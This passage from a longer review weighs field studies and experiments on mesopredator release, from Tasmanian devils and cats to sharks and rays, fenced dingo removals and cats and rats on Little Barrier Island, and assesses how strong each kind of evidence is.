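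For *A native apex predator limits an invasive mesopredator and protects native prey*, Cunningham, Johnson and Jones (2020) chose 28 sites from the north-east, where devils had lived with the disease for about 20 years, to the north-west, where it had not arrived. All were in reserves without hunting or recent logging. At each site they placed 14 cameras with a food lure along two kilometres of quiet road and left them for at least 39 days. They could tell most tabby cats apart by their markings, so they could estimate how many cats each site had. For the other species they calculated an index of abundance, corrected for how easily the cameras detected each one. They then fitted a set of linked regressions to test which species' numbers depended on those of other species.

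Devils were 83% less abundant at the sites with a long history of disease. Cats were on average 58% more abundant at diseased sites than at disease-free ones. Cats were always scarce where devils were common, but plentiful at only some of the sites where devils were rare. This is the pattern to expect if devils set an upper limit on cat numbers and other factors, such as food, determine how close cats get to it.

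The southern brown bandicoot, a native marsupial prey species weighing about a kilogram, was abundant only where cats were scarce. The evidence for this second step, from cats to bandicoots, is weaker than for the first. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a line along the upper edge of the bandicoot counts to estimate the most bandicoots a site could have for a given number of cats. With 28 sites, a handful determine where that line runs. Wallabies, which devils eat, also became more common after the disease arrived, and sites with many wallabies had fewer bandicoots too. Cats may therefore not have caused all of the harm to bandicoots.

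An earlier camera study had concluded that devils do not limit cats. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the study covered only places where the disease had been present for more than five years, so it had no sites with many devils for comparison. A comparison can miss a real effect if every place in it has already lost its top predator.

The spotted-tailed quoll, a native predator about the size of a cat, did not increase, but its behaviour did change. Other studies found that where devils are rare, quolls eat more carrion and are more active at the hours devils prefer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that native predators evolved alongside devils and learned to share the island with them, for instance by keeping out of their way, whereas cats arrived without such habits and so suffer more from devils. They call this speculative. They cite San Diego in support, saying that coyotes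 affected the introduced cats and opossums more than the native foxes, raccoons and skunks. But that is true only when comparing sites with and without coyotes. When Crooks and Soulé looked at coyote abundance, they found as strong a relation for native foxes as for opossums, and a weaker one for cats.

Food is a simpler explanation for the quolls. Their numbers followed those of the pademelon, a small wallaby that is their main prey, and pademelons did not increase after the disease arrived. If food was limiting the quolls, losing the devils would not have increased their numbers much.

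The Tasmanian comparison is among the strongest because people did not cause the devils' decline. Its weakness is that the disease spread from east to west, so the sites that have had it longest are all in the drier east. Cunningham and colleagues matched the sites for rainfall, vegetation and elevation, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Reestablishment of native top-predator suppresses invasive competitor in coastal Norway* reports a similar effect in reverse, in which a native predator returned and reduced an introduced rival.

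### Lynx, wolves and foxes in Sweden

People nearly eliminated wolves and lynx from Sweden during the nineteenth century. Lynx returned to south-central Sweden in the 1950s and wolves in the 1980s. A study published in 2007 used 90 years of hunting statistics to compare the loss of these predators, the spread of farming, and differences in the land's productivity as possible causes of the rise in red foxes. Foxes increased as wolves and lynx declined, and the increase was largest in productive regions. Farming mattered mainly through its effect on the large predators.

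This fits Holt and Polis's models, in which release is larger in richer habitats. A study of one district can therefore find a large release or none, depending on its soil and climate.

Pasanen-Mortensen, Elmhagen and colleagues (2017), in *The changing contribution of top-down and bottom-up limitation*, tried to separate the causes over a longer period. They measured how fox density varies with lynx density, land use and winter temperature in recent Finnish and Swedish data. They then estimated these conditions across 22,650 square kilometres in 1830, 1920, 2010 and 2050, and calculated the resulting fox density. The calculated density was lowest in 1830, with many lynx, cold winters and little cropland, and highest in 1920, when the lynx were gone, winters were milder and farmland had expanded. By 2010, returning lynx had reduced fox density, but not to the 1830 level. Lynx density would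 have to rise by 79% to offset the effect of a warmer climate by 2050.

These are projections, not fox counts, and they assume that foxes in 1830 responded to lynx as foxes do now. Still, they show that returning a top predator to its old numbers may not restore the old balance, because the mesopredator's food supply may have grown in the meantime.

Elmhagen, Ludwig and colleagues studied the reverse of release in Finland, where lynx were returning to areas they had lost, and found that the lynx gradually reduced fox numbers. Where lynx controlled the foxes, more productive land supported more hares but no more foxes, while in areas of mesopredator release it supported more foxes but no more hares. This is evidence of a cascade as well as a release, since the released foxes seem to have kept the hares from benefiting from the richer land.

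By contrast, a later study, *Fear or food* (2017), found that foxes in south-central Sweden were more common where lynx were more common, and that wolves made no difference to fox numbers across the region as a whole. The share of farmland was the best predictor of fox numbers. Wikenros, Aronsson and colleagues counted fox, lynx and wolf tracks crossing set routes through the snow from 2001 to 2003.

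Wikenros and colleagues had adjusted for farmland, so the preference of both lynx and foxes for farmland doesn't fully explain the last result. They suggest that foxes seek out areas with lynx to scavenge their roe deer kills, while avoiding the lynx themselves. They also say an unmeasured factor may attract both animals. Under either explanation, the result doesn't show that lynx fail to limit foxes. Lynx had been back for decades by 2001, and comparing places that all have lynx nearby can't show how many foxes there would be without lynx. Radio-tracking elsewhere in Sweden found that lynx killed enough foxes to limit the fox population.

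Within wolf territories, fox tracks fell by half in the first two years after wolves settled, then recovered almost to their earlier level. Wolves seem to eat very few foxes, since fewer than 0.2% of 2,091 wolf droppings from Scandinavia contained fox hair. Wikenros and colleagues therefore think the foxes were avoiding an unfamiliar danger until they learned to live with it, though the statistical support for any wolf effect was weak. A survey would have found strong suppression in the second year of a wolf territory but little in the fifth.

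Farmland makes up about 2% of the land along survey routes inside wolf territories, compared with 8% in the study area as a whole. Wolves live where foxes would be scarce anyway, as in the invented region of farmed and forested districts.

### Range maps, bounties and an extra rank

A 2009 study looked for mesopredator release across North America by comparing past and present range maps for 36 carnivore species. The older maps were based on sightings from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The study reported that all seven apex predators had lost range, from 2% for the polar bear to 76% for the jaguar, while 60% of mesopredator ranges had grown. Coyotes gained the most, at 40%. On average, apex predators lost 42% of their range and mesopredators lost 3%. Historically, almost no part of the continent had more than nine mesopredator species for each apex predator species, but some parts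 now have 17.

The headline figure sounds stronger than the underlying numbers. In the study's list, 14 of the 26 mesopredators with both an old and a new map (54%) gained range, six of them by less than 3%. Others lost a lot of range, including the fisher (47%) and the marten (19%), both of which people trapped for fur.

The maps show a large shift in the balance between top predators and mesopredators, but not its cause. Farming, trapping and cities spread over the same two centuries, and an animal that does well around people would have expanded its range with or without wolves. Range maps also record only where a species lives, so they would miss a tenfold increase in a mesopredator's numbers within its old range, and they contain no data on prey.

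Newsome, Greenville and colleagues (2017), in *Top predators constrain mesopredator distributions*, went further by using numbers of animals. According to The Wildlife Society's *In high numbers apex predators suppress lesser ones*, they compared bounty and hunting records for pairs of predators near the edges of the larger one's range in Canada, central Europe and Australia. The larger predator suppressed the smaller one in all three places, especially where the larger one was numerous. A single local cause, such as one country's farming policy, is therefore an unlikely explanation. But bounty records count dead animals, so they also depend on how hard people hunted.

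With more than three ranks, the effect of losing the top predator can change direction, because animals two ranks below it benefit from its presence but animals three ranks below may not. Levi and Wilmers, in *Wolves–coyotes–foxes*, used 30 years of records from Minnesota and found that wolves suppress coyotes, which helps foxes. Losing wolves there would release the coyotes and harm the foxes, and the animals that foxes hunt might gain. In San Diego, coyotes help songbirds by suppressing foxes and cats, so if wolves returned to such a place, they could harm the songbirds.

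### Sharks, rays and scallops

The best-known marine case came from the east coast of the United States. Myers, Baum and colleagues (2007), in *Cascading Effects of the Loss of Apex Predatory Sharks*, combined 17 scientific surveys with fishery records from 1970 to 2005. They concluded that fishing had reduced all 11 species of large shark that eat rays, skates and smaller sharks. Of 14 prey species, 12 had increased.

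The most important was the cownose ray, which eats shellfish. They estimated that its numbers had risen about tenfold since the mid-1970s, to perhaps 40 million. If each ray ate 210 grams of shellfish a day for 100 days in Chesapeake Bay, the rays would eat 840,000 metric tons a year. Fishermen in Virginia and Maryland landed 300 tons of shellfish in 2003.

Myers and colleagues also reported experiments on the bottom link of the chain, where rays eat bay scallops. In 1983 and 1984, sampling before and after the rays' autumn migration through North Carolina had found no effect on the scallops. From 1996 on, almost every scallop died at sites that began with more than about two adults per square metre. Stockades that kept the rays out prevented most of these deaths. By 2004, too few scallops survived into autumn to sustain North Carolina's century-old scallop fishery. Review articles and books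 on marine ecology cited the case widely.

In *Critical assessment and ramifications of a purported marine trophic cascade*, Grubbs, Carlson and colleagues (2016) proposed five minimum requirements for a cascade of this kind and reexamined both links against them.

| Requirement | Sharks and rays | Rays and shellfish |
|---|---|---|
| Predator falls as prey rises, or the reverse, at the same time | No | No |
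| Predator and prey live in the same places at the same times | Yes | Yes |
| Prey can multiply quickly compared with the predator | No | Yes |
| Prey is a large part of the predator's diet | No | No |
| Predator is the main cause of the prey's deaths by predation | No | No |

The shark figures came mainly from one survey, which the University of North Carolina ran at two fixed points off the coast. It showed declines of 87% to 99%, but it caught very few animals of some species, including only five smooth hammerheads in over three decades. A survey in Virginia, about 200 kilometres away on the same migration route, also showed sharks declining in the 1980s. After that, sandbar, dusky and blacktip sharks stayed rare in the North Carolina survey but increased in the Virginia one. Rays were increasing over the same years, so whether rays rose as sharks fell depends on which survey one uses.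 Stock assessments that draw on many data sources put the declines at 66% for sandbar sharks and 80% for dusky sharks, and Grubbs and colleagues do not dispute that the sharks declined.

The claim about the rays is weaker. A female cownose ray matures at seven or eight years old, has one pup a year, and produces fewer than 14 in her life. From these figures, Grubbs and colleagues calculated a population growth rate between −0.018 and 0.032 a year, with a median of 0.008. Myers and colleagues had estimated 0.087 from the surveys. Over thirty years, a population grows almost fourteenfold at 0.087 and by about a quarter at 0.008.

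Both sides knew that the rays breed slowly but drew opposite conclusions from it. Myers and colleagues noted that such fast growth would be an anomaly among fishes unless natural deaths had once been much more common, and inferred that sharks used to kill many more rays. Grubbs and colleagues concluded that the growth had not happened, and that the numbers seemed to rise because survey methods had changed or the rays had moved. The diet data support Grubbs and colleagues. In 39 published studies of what these sharks eat, the only species found to have eaten cownose rays were blacktip sharks (6 of 174) and sandbar sharks (2 of 608). Cobia, a large bony fish, ate them more often. Diets recorded after the sharks had declined might understate what a full population once ate, but they give no evidence that sharks ever controlled the rays.

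The shellfish also declined too early for the increase in rays to explain it. Oyster landings in Virginia and Maryland were at record lows by the mid-1980s, and North Carolina's bay scallops collapsed after a toxic algal bloom in 1987 and 1988. The large increases in ray counts came in the early to mid-1990s. Oysters and scallops also declined in New England, which is outside the rays' range.

Grubbs and colleagues make a weaker case against the stockades. They object that the fences might have kept out other predators, and that the heavy losses at the main site, Oscar Shoal, did not occur at nearby sites with many scallops. Even so, rays probably strip dense patches of scallops, and they could slow the recovery of a population that something else had already reduced. That would be ordinary predation, which can happen without anyone removing the sharks.

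The original claim led seafood companies, fishery managers and some environmental groups to promote a new ray fishery as a way to protect shellfish, under the slogan "Save the Bay, Eat a Ray". Recorded catches in Chesapeake Bay reached 186 metric tons in a year, with no catch limit and no estimate of the ray population.

A newer case from South Africa is similar. *Evidence of cascading ecosystem effects following the loss of white sharks* (2025) reports that after white sharks disappeared from False Bay, seals and sevengill sharks became more common, while the small fish that seals eat and the small sharks that sevengills eat became scarcer. Both food chains changed as predicted, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a change in only one. But the study had no comparison bay that kept its white sharks, and fishing or a change in the water could also have reduced the small fish.

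### How often release occurs

Well-known cases are a biased sample, because a study that finds a dramatic effect attracts more attention than one that finds no effect. Several recent reviews have tried to count all the studies instead.

van Schaik, van Kuijk and Sterck (2025), in *Understanding mesopredator responses to changes in apex predator populations in Europe*, collected 47 European studies covering 38 pairs of apex predator and mesopredator. They tested the usual prediction, that mesopredators increase when apex predators decline, and also the reverse, that mesopredators decline when apex predators return. Most of the evidence supported the hypothesis for only 10 of the 38 pairs. For 17 pairs, at least one result went the opposite way, as with the Swedish foxes that were more common near lynx. The prediction worked better when the apex predator was clearly larger than the mesopredator,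 and when the mesopredator got most of its food by hunting. Van Schaik and colleagues advise against treating release as the default expectation.

Gogoi's *The hidden battle among predators* summarizes a worldwide review, also from 2025, in which Emily Madsen and colleagues graded the strength of evidence that one predator suppresses another. Of more than 5,200 papers, 176 met the review's criteria. About 51% of these offered weak evidence, from comparisons of species at different locations, like most of the San Diego analysis. Another 28% offered moderate evidence, from population trends over time, and 20% offered strong evidence, from consistent suppression over a long period. Dogs and their relatives were suppressed most often. The review included only studies that showed one predator possibly suppressing another, so these percentages don't measure how often release happens.

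UC Santa Cruz's *What happens to ecosystems when you restore iconic top predators?* (2025) reports that a review of more than 170 studies from North America, led by the ecologist Chris Wilmers, found that large carnivores reduce the abundance of smaller ones by about 18% on average. This figure is also a correlation. It is much smaller than the differences in San Diego and Tasmania suggest, and an 18% change in a mesopredator's abundance would often have no detectable effect on prey.

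Many of these studies concern predators that have come back, which is a poor guide to the effects of losing them. Large carnivores are returning to land with more people, more rubbish and different prey. *Carrion from large carnivores and food from humans subsidize mesocarnivores year round* gives these changes as the reason restored carnivores have not widely suppressed smaller ones, and cites a review in which only about a quarter of studies found the predicted effect. Wilmers thinks that restoring what an ecosystem lost with its large carnivores could take 50 to 100 years or more. So killing off wolves could have caused a strong mesopredator release even if their return has had a weak effect in the first decades.

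All of these reviews mainly cover predator numbers, so they provide much less evidence about the cascade, the step that matters for the third premise of the AI argument. Field evidence for that step is limited to bandicoots in Tasmania, hares in Finland, scrub birds in San Diego and a few other cases. In each, the link between the mesopredator and its prey is less secure than the link between the two predators.

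Better comparisons can reduce these doubts. Radio collars can help distinguish suppression from differences in habitat by showing whether apex predators kill enough mesopredators to matter. In Spain, some researchers thought mongooses were scarce near Iberian lynx because the two species prefer different habitats, but a later analysis that modelled both explanations found more support for suppression by lynx. In Illinois, raccoons did not avoid coyotes, and coyotes killed so few of them that habitat probably explains why raccoons elsewhere are scarcer where coyotes are more common. Long records from many places can also rule out explanations that apply to only one of them.

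Statistical adjustment cannot correct for a cause that nobody measured. Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, attribute the mixed evidence largely to researchers' continued use of designs that support only weak inferences. In a stronger design, researchers remove the top predator from some areas, leave it in similar ones, and compare what happens next.

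## Experiments and eradications that removed a top predator

New Zealand conservationists unintentionally came close to running such an experiment on Little Barrier Island, off the country's northern coast. They killed its last feral cats in 1980 and its last rats in 2004, both times to protect native wildlife. Records of nesting seabirds cover the periods with both cats and rats, with only rats, and with neither. There was no control island, so researchers can compare Little Barrier only with its own past.

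### Cats, rats and petrels on Little Barrier Island

Cook's petrel is about the size of a pigeon, and about 50,000 pairs nest in burrows on the island. Cats ate adults and chicks, and Pacific rats, which had been there for centuries, ate eggs and chicks. Matt Rayner of the University of Auckland and colleagues recorded chick survival from 2004 to 2007 and compared it with records going back to the early 1970s. According to the NZ Herald, 32% of breeding burrows produced a fledged chick when both predators were present, 9% when only rats remained, and 59% after the rats were gone too.

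Rayner's explanation is that cats had kept rat numbers down, so once the cats were gone the rats multiplied and took more eggs and chicks. The evidence comes from the chicks and includes no counts of the rats. Griffiths, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication*, describe the rise in rat numbers as a hypothesis. The cats' diet offers some support for it. Imber, West and Cooper (2003), in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)*, report that the petrels are almost entirely absent from May to August, and that rats were the cats' main prey in August. Cats may therefore have reduced the number of rats just before the petrels began to breed.

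Imber and colleagues followed marked burrows near the summit from 1971. On average, 33% raised a chick over seven seasons up to 1982, compared with less than 13% over five seasons between 1984 and 2003. Two details don't fit the explanation well. Breeding success fell from 40% in the first two seasons to 26–29% in the mid-1970s, when cats seem to have been increasing. Imber and colleagues attribute this to cats killing parents and to a poor season for finding food at sea. And in 1981–82, after the cats were gone, 31% of burrows still raised a chick. Rats can multiply within a year, so the delay is odd, though one season is weak evidence.

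The second eradication is much better evidence that rats caused the low success. According to Griffiths and colleagues, an average of 5% of burrows on high ground produced a chick before the rats died, and about 60% did the following season. Poor fishing or inexperienced parents wouldn't explain such a sudden recovery. The conclusion that cats had been holding the rats back depends on the earlier drop, not on this recovery.

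Rats did much less harm at lower elevations. Imber and colleagues found the same pattern on Whenua Hou, an island at the other end of the country that had rats but no cats.

| Place | Cats and rats | Rats, no cats | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Barrier, Rayner's figures | 32% | 9% | 59% |
| Little Barrier, one site at 60 m, 2003 | – | 68% | – |
| Whenua Hou, about 250 m | – | 32% | 77% |
| Whenua Hou, 30–100 m | – | 66% | 72% |

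Rayner's team called the small effect at low altitudes "puzzling", according to Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats*. The most likely explanation is that rats on the lower slopes had a wider range of other food. This fits the model by Russell and colleagues, in which rats with plenty of vegetation to eat take fewer chicks. It fits less well with Fan and colleagues' threshold, under which other food makes rats more dangerous by increasing their numbers. But without rat counts at both altitudes, the comparison is a weak test of the two models.

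Cats had also been killing adult petrels, and those deaths must be weighed against the lost chicks. In the 1975–76 season, a count along 8 kilometres of track found 156 petrels killed by cats. At that rate, the island's 50 kilometres of track would have had about 975. Imber and colleagues found four bodies off the track for each one on it, which brings the total to about 5,000.

After the cats were removed, breeding success fell from 32% to 9%, which across 50,000 pairs is a loss of about 11,500 chicks a year. In Russell and colleagues' model petrel, about one fledgling in five survives to breed, so the loss would amount to 2,300 future breeders, less than half the number of birds that the cats killed. On these figures, removing the cats helped the population even though it lowered breeding success.

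The margin between the gain and the loss is uncertain. Cats probably killed more petrels in the mid-1970s than in most years, and if they usually killed half as many, the gain and the loss would be about equal. No one has shown that Cook's petrels survive at the rates in the model, either. Imber and colleagues noticed that the population was slowly declining and that it grew for a while after the cats were gone, but they expected the lack of young birds to cause a further decline. The population may therefore have been declining both with cats and without them.

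The black petrel, a larger species on the same island, did much better. According to Griffiths and colleagues, cats had killed up to 67% of fledglings as they emerged from their burrows, and between 1% and 28% of the adults at the colony. Breeding pairs have since increased from an estimated 50–100 to as many as 600. In 1996, with rats still present, 72% of nests succeeded, up from 50% in 1977. Skinks (small lizards) seem to have declined between the two eradications, and catches of them rose 18-fold after the rats were gone. So removing the cats probably harmed some of the rats' prey and clearly helped others.

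Little Barrier is not typical of cat eradications. *Cat Gets Its Tern* reviews the literature and concludes that they have usually helped seabirds, but that growing rat populations have sometimes slowed the recovery. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, people began removing cats in 2010 and planned to remove the rats afterwards. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* uses this case to estimate combined predation by cats and rats on ground-nesting tropicbirds, so that managers can avoid a mesopredator release.

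### Dingoes, with and without fences

The strongest evidence against release comes from Australia, where farmers poison, trap and shoot dingoes to protect their sheep and goats. Dingoes, wild dogs weighing about 16 kilograms, are the mainland's largest land predators. Foxes and feral cats, both introduced by Europeans, have helped drive many native mammals extinct. If dingoes suppress foxes and cats, killing dingoes could endanger the surviving mammals.

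In a series of experiments across Australia, Benjamin Allen and colleagues compared areas where people repeatedly laid poison baits for dingoes with unbaited areas (*Intraguild relationships between sympatric predators exposed to lethal control*, 2013). Foxes, cats and goannas (large lizards) were usually at least as common in the unbaited areas as in the baited ones, and their numbers did not increase after baiting.

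Johnson, Crowther and colleagues (2014) disputed this conclusion in *Experiments in no-impact control of dingoes*. Castle and colleagues report that the main objection was that dingoes soon returned to the baited areas from the surrounding land, so the experiments did not strictly test what happens without dingoes. Allen, Allen and colleagues answered in *Reply to the criticism by Johnson et al. (2014)* that their experiments supported the strongest inferences possible on open rangeland. Castle and colleagues, who include Allen, later accepted that Johnson was right about immigration and noted that Thomas Newsome and others had also called for tests in fenced areas.

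Castle and colleagues ran such a test at two sites in semi-arid Queensland, Morven and Tambo. Groups of livestock farmers there had built 1.8-metre fences around 3,763 and 2,265 square kilometres, each area large enough for hundreds of dingoes. The farmers then baited, trapped and shot dingoes inside. At each site, the researchers compared the fenced land with similar land outside, where people killed dingoes only sporadically.

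To measure predator abundance, they prepared patches of smooth sand a kilometre apart along dirt roads, 122 at Morven and 94 at Tambo. Three times a year, they counted the tracks on three consecutive days, raking the sand smooth after each count. They used the number of tracks per patch per night as an index of each species' abundance. They made 14 surveys at each site over four to five years. They also searched at night with a spotlight but saw too few predators to analyse.

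At Morven, trappers caught 354 dingoes in the first year after the fence closed. The dingo index inside the fence fell from between 0.07 and 0.10 in the first year of the study to zero in the last, while dingoes increased outside. Foxes, cats and goannas did not increase inside the fence relative to outside. They did not increase at Tambo either, although cats' winter activity may have risen. But Tambo was a weak test because dingo numbers fell faster outside the fence than inside, where they fell by 41% to 73%, depending on the season. Some cattle farmers inside the fence had not joined in the killing.

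That leaves Morven as the only site where the removal clearly worked, and foxes and cats were scarce there throughout. Inside the fence, the fox index averaged 0.01 and the cat index 0.02, or about two fox tracks and four cat tracks in each survey of 64 patches over three nights. The experiment is good evidence against a large release, such as a tenfold rise in foxes. But a doubling would have raised the fox count only from about two tracks to four, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

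Timing also limits the result. A severe drought in the final year at Morven caused predator numbers to crash, so Castle and colleagues excluded that year's surveys when they compared trends inside and outside the fence. The remaining surveys cover less than three years after the fence closed. People had also been trapping dingoes there since at least 2011, so the land was already disturbed when the study began.

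Another difficulty is that the poison used to control dingoes also kills foxes and sometimes cats, as Castle and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that the fences may have slowed foxes from moving in. Either effect could hide a release. They correctly reply that studies claiming a release had the same problem with poison, but this doesn't make their own inference about what would happen if only the dingoes disappeared more reliable. The experiment is more informative about whether dingo control, as farmers practise it, leads to more foxes and cats.

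### Which designs count as evidence

Castle and colleagues argue that nearly all the evidence for release after dingo control comes from single surveys and correlations, while nearly all the evidence against it comes from large experiments. Correlations can suggest a cause, they say, but have "no power whatsoever" to demonstrate one. They would accept a study that tracked predators over time in treated and untreated areas and found that foxes or cats increased as dingoes declined, but they say no such study exists. They attribute the contrary view to a "romantic religious belief".

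Their opponents have not changed their position. Newsome, Greenville and colleagues (2017), in *The case for a dingo reintroduction in Australia remains strong*, defended a proposal to return dingoes to places that have lost them. Mike Letnic, whose field comparisons are among the main evidence for release, co-wrote the paper. An open letter to South Australia's environment minister on ConservationBytes (2023) maintained that killing dingoes helps foxes and cats increase. The nine studies it lists for the dingo's ecological importance include several by Letnic but not the fenced experiment.

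Castle and colleagues expected critics to argue that footprint counts can't track changes in abundance, or that a different statistical method would have found an effect. They answer that many studies, including some that reported a release, have used the same counts. That is a fair defense of the method in general, but the problem at Morven is the small number of tracks, which a different statistical method wouldn't make up for.

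Castle and colleagues are right that a good experiment is better evidence than a good correlation. Farmers chose where to build the fences and when to kill dingoes, so existing differences in habitat could not easily have explained a later rise in foxes inside a fence. Castle and colleagues are also right that a result their critics had asked for should count for something when it goes against the critics. But their claim about correlations goes too far. The Tasmanian comparison, in which disease removed the devils, supports a causal conclusion, though less firmly than a controlled removal would. An experiment with few animals to count may also be less informative than a field comparison with many.

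The results are also hard to generalize, because Morven and Tambo are in one region with one climate, and the researchers chose them from a group of similar fenced areas there. The results can show that release did not follow dingo removal in those conditions, but not that dingoes never limit foxes or cats. Castle and colleagues also argue that dingoes cannot strongly suppress foxes and cats, because both spread across Australia despite the dingoes. That spread shows that dingoes didn't keep foxes and cats out, but not how many there would be without dingoes.

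### Release without a fall in prey

In Texas, Scott Henke and Fred Bryant removed coyotes and reported in 1999 that smaller predators had become more common, but so had rodents. Coyotes eat rodents too, so the simplest explanation is that the additional foxes and other smaller predators killed fewer rodents than the coyotes would have.

An experiment in a Spanish stream found the same thing. The Mediterranean barbel, a fish about 10 centimetres long, is often the top predator in streams that partly dry out in summer. A 2003 wildfire wiped it out in some streams near Barcelona. For *Small but Powerful*, Rodríguez-Lozano, Verkaik and colleagues (2015) placed nine one-metre-square cages in a pool of one of these streams. The mesh kept fish in but let insects and other invertebrates through. The researchers gave invertebrates three weeks to colonize the cages, then put no barbels in three cages,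 two in each of another three, and four in each of the rest.

Two weeks later, the cages with four barbels had 46% fewer invertebrates than those with none. Predatory invertebrates, such as water beetles and damselfly larvae, and plant-eating ones were both more common without fish, so the loss of barbels released the mesopredators and their prey together. Less algae grew in the cages without fish, as expected if more plant-eaters were grazing on it.

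This experiment was well controlled, but two weeks is too short to show how the populations would settle. Given more time, the growing number of predatory invertebrates might have reduced the plant-eaters. Invertebrates could also leave through the mesh, so some of the difference may come from animals escaping the cages with fish. But the result shows that prey can gain at first from the loss of a top predator, even if mesopredator release has already begun.

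### Foxes and cats, stoats and ferrets

Removing a predator can change how smaller predators live without increasing their numbers. In *Mesopredator Management* (2017), Molsher, Newsome and colleagues studied red foxes and feral cats around a lake in New South Wales where people had wiped out the dingoes, leaving foxes as the largest predators. They counted both species by spotlight at four sites for 16 months, then shot and poisoned foxes at two of them for almost three years. Foxes became 3.8 to 10.6 times scarcer there than at the untreated sites, but cat numbers did not change.

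The cats' habits did change where foxes had become scarce. Cats there ate more carrion and invertebrates and foraged more in the open. They also seem to have used smaller home ranges, but this holds only for the seven cats tracked through all three seasons. Molsher and colleagues tested many kinds of food and habitat, which makes some chance findings likely, and they advise caution about the diet results. Still, the cats' move into the open counts as release under the 2009 definition. Small animals that live in open country could be in more danger even though the number of cats did not increase.

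Cats were scarce at all four sites, and a drought and then a rabbit disease reduced their food during the study. Foxes and cats have interacted differently elsewhere. Molsher and colleagues cite a study in which indices of cat abundance tripled after people controlled both dingoes and foxes. They also cite work in Western Australia, where cats became the main predators of woylies, which are small marsupials, in areas where people controlled foxes.

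*Niche partitioning in a guild of invasive mammalian predators* (Garvey, Glen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on two areas of New Zealand farmland 15 kilometres apart, each with 40 automatic cameras. Cats and ferrets were the top predators, and stoats, smaller relatives of ferrets, were the mesopredators. Trappers removed cats and ferrets from one area in 2014 and left the other alone. Cameras in the trapped area recorded no stoats until after the trapping, but six months later stoats were the predators they recorded most often.

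The study compared only one trapped area with one untouched area, so a local cause other than the trapping is possible. The stoats can't simply have bred from a population that the cameras were already recording, so they must have moved in from nearby or been there unrecorded and become bolder. Either would be mesopredator release, but neither shows that the region had more stoats.

Garvey and colleagues also found that the presence of top predators can make things worse for particular prey. Cats and ferrets were active at the same times as the rats, mice and rabbits they hunt. Stoats avoided the cats and ferrets by hunting at other times, which kept the stoats from the most abundant prey and increased the pressure on native birds active by day. Removing the cats and ferrets might therefore have led stoats to hunt these birds less by day, even if the number of stoats increased.

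### Conditions for a release

These removals are too few and too different to yield firm rules, but they suggest some conditions for mesopredator release. One is that the top predator has to stay away long enough for the mesopredator to respond. Baited dingoes returned within months, whereas the cats of Little Barrier could not come back. Smaller predators can also return after people kill them. *Impacts of Mesopredator Control* (Conner and Morris, 2015) pooled 34 studies of predator removal lasting more than a year. About as many foxes, raccoons and coyotes were killed in the last year as in the first, so animals from the surrounding land had probably replaced the dead ones. The time needed varies with the kind of response. Stoats appeared within six months of a single round of trapping, while Morven's foxes did not increase over a much longer period without dingoes.

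Release also requires that the top predator was limiting the mesopredator. Rats made up much of the cats' winter food on Little Barrier. In New South Wales, Molsher and colleagues found little sign that foxes killed cats, and cat numbers did not rise after the foxes were removed. They cite research suggesting that one predator is most likely to kill another if it weighs 2 to 5.4 times as much. A fox there weighs only about 1.5 times as much as a cat. Dingoes fall within that range for both foxes and cats, but removing them at Morven had no visible effect, so relative size alone doesn't predict release.

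The mesopredator also needs food and safety from other dangers, or it will stay scarce whether or not the top predator is there. Rats on a forested island could live on plants and insects when the petrels were away. At Morven, dry conditions and poison baits may have kept foxes and cats scarce after the dingoes were gone. Castle and colleagues disagree that dry conditions did so. They point out that dingoes increased outside the fence, so there was enough food for predator numbers to grow, and that theory predicts dingoes suppress other predators most in dry country, where predators compete for scarce prey. These are good arguments that drought wasn't the whole explanation, at least before the final year, but they don't rule out poison, which was used much more heavily inside the fence.

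The models test for a cascade by weighing the added harm from the mesopredator against the harm the top predator used to do, and the result differed among prey. Texas rodents and stream invertebrates gained from the loss of a predator that had been eating them. Cook's petrels on high ground raised fewer chicks, while those near the shore were largely unaffected. The third premise of the AI argument requires harm to prey. Of these removals, Little Barrier's provides the best evidence of such harm, but it is doubtful that the petrel population as a whole was harmed.

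Little Barrier differs from Morven in climate, predators, prey, size and length of study, so comparing them can't show which condition mattered. Comparing high and low ground on Little Barrier is more useful because the predators and the eradications were the same on both. Experiments that vary one condition at a time, such as removing dingoes from fenced areas with and without poison baits for foxes, could identify the conditions much more reliably. They would also have to record where and when the smaller predators hunt, since the cats in New South Wales changed their habits without changing in number.

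## Studies of animals' fear of predators and of people

After people shot and poisoned the foxes around the lake in New South Wales, the cats there foraged more in the open, although foxes seem to have killed few cats. A likely explanation is that the cats were less afraid. An apex predator kills only some of the animals ranked below it, but all of them have to watch for it, and they can't hunt while they hide. Once the predator is gone, they can hunt more right away, even before they breed.

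### Groupers on coral reefs

Stallings (2008), in *Indirect Effects of an Exploited Predator on Recruitment of Coral-Reef Fishes*, tested how much of a cascade fear can explain. On 20 isolated reef patches in the Bahamas, Stallings varied the number of Nassau groupers, large fish that people catch for food. Two smaller grouper species, the coney and the graysby, eat young reef fish. Nassau groupers are big enough to eat both species but feed mainly on invertebrates.

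On reefs with more Nassau groupers, the small groupers hid more, foraged less and grew more slowly, and more young fish joined the reef population. Stallings also recorded whether the small groupers stayed on the reefs, and concluded that the young fish benefited only because the small groupers changed their behaviour.

The island models' rule of thumb doesn't capture this effect. If 100 small groupers hunt half as often, they eat about as many young fish as 50 groupers hunting normally, but the number of groupers stays the same.

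Stallings's 2007 dissertation, *Indirect effects of fishing on predators and their prey*, also used volunteer divers' surveys from across the Caribbean. Where more people lived, there were fewer predatory fish and fewer species of them, and a few small species dominated. Mesopredator release would produce this pattern if fishing had removed the big groupers, but heavily populated coasts differ from sparsely populated ones in many ways besides fishing.

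*Native grouper indirectly ameliorates the negative effects of invasive lionfish* (Ellis and Faletti, 2016) reports a similar experiment in Florida Bay. Lionfish, which invaded from the Indian and Pacific Oceans, eat large numbers of young reef fish. Red groupers apparently don't eat lionfish, but they are territorial and charge at other fish. Ellis and Faletti chose 16 pits in the limestone sea floor, each home to a red grouper at the start, and assigned four to each treatment: a lionfish, a red grouper, both, or neither. Divers counted the young fish every week for six weeks.

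Pits with only a lionfish had 83.7% fewer young fish than pits with neither predator, while pits with only a grouper had 154% more. The number of young fish in pits with both predators did not differ from the number in pits with neither.

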